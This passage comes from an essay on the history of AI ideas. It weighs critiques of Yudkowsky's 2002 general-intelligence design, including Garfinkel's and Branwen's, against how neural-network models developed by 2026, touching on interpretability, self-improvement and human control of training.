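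Garfinkel answered that he called the theory wrong mainly because, as far as he knew, nobody had built anything significant on it in about fifteen years. He saw no sign that it was the start of a promising but slower path to general AI. He agreed that Hanson's record was not good either, since Hanson had been too hopeful about Cyc and about minds with many separate modules. But he thought Hanson was closer to the truth in stressing computing power and data. He found it hard to defend the idea that a small team with the computers of the mid-2000s could find some deep insights and build an AI able to take over the world.

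Branwen was right that the success of one method does not refute a theory about another. Two different designs might both produce a mind, as birds and aeroplanes both fly. But Branwen's account of Yudkowsky's beliefs fits the later years better than 2002. In April 2002 Yudkowsky still held that neural networks were generic but not general, and he clearly did not expect one to become a mind. A short, general program that learns almost everything is also close to what he then dismissed as physics envy, and far from a supersystem of specially designed parts.

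Garfinkel's evidence shows that the theory was unproductive, not that it was false. The paper described a mind without giving a method for building one, and Yudkowsky stopped working on it, so a lack of results was likely even if the description was right. But he had named building a mind as one of the two tests that mattered, and twenty years without an attempt gave nobody a reason to believe that the theory would pass. Another commenter complained that Garfinkel was using predictions from more than twenty years earlier that Yudkowsky had since disavowed. That is a good reason not to judge his present views by the paper, but it does not defend the paper itself.

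### The design and the AI of 2026

General ability came from large neural networks, which learn nearly all their abilities from data. Gingell's 2000 proposal to start with a learning system and raw data was much closer to this than Yudkowsky's layered design.

Yudkowsky had advised in 2002 that an AI could do without inner speech and learn to converse late in its development. The leading models of 2026 instead learned from enormous amounts of text from the beginning, which gave them much of what people had already discovered and written down.

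Yudkowsky was right that programmers could not write a mind's concepts by hand. Today's neural networks form their own concepts, as he wanted. But nobody designed a sensory modality for billiards beforehand, and nobody has found the form of concept he was looking for.

He was also right about the main drawback of neural networks. He had decided against using them as mindstuff, the material for an AI's concepts, because people could not easily understand or repair them. Developers can inspect every number in today's networks, but they cannot fully explain how those numbers produce an answer.

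In 2001, Fehlinger asked what would happen to a seed AI if its mind had no readable source code. Leading models now write and refine software, as Scientific American reports, but what a model has learned is still stored in numbers that nobody can read as a program. A better model usually comes from another round of training, not from a model rewriting its own mind.

Large teams of people still choose the goals and run the training, and AI companies earn money from models that write programs. Billy Brown had suggested something like this in December 1998, when he proposed selling the AI as a programming tool and letting people decide on each improvement.
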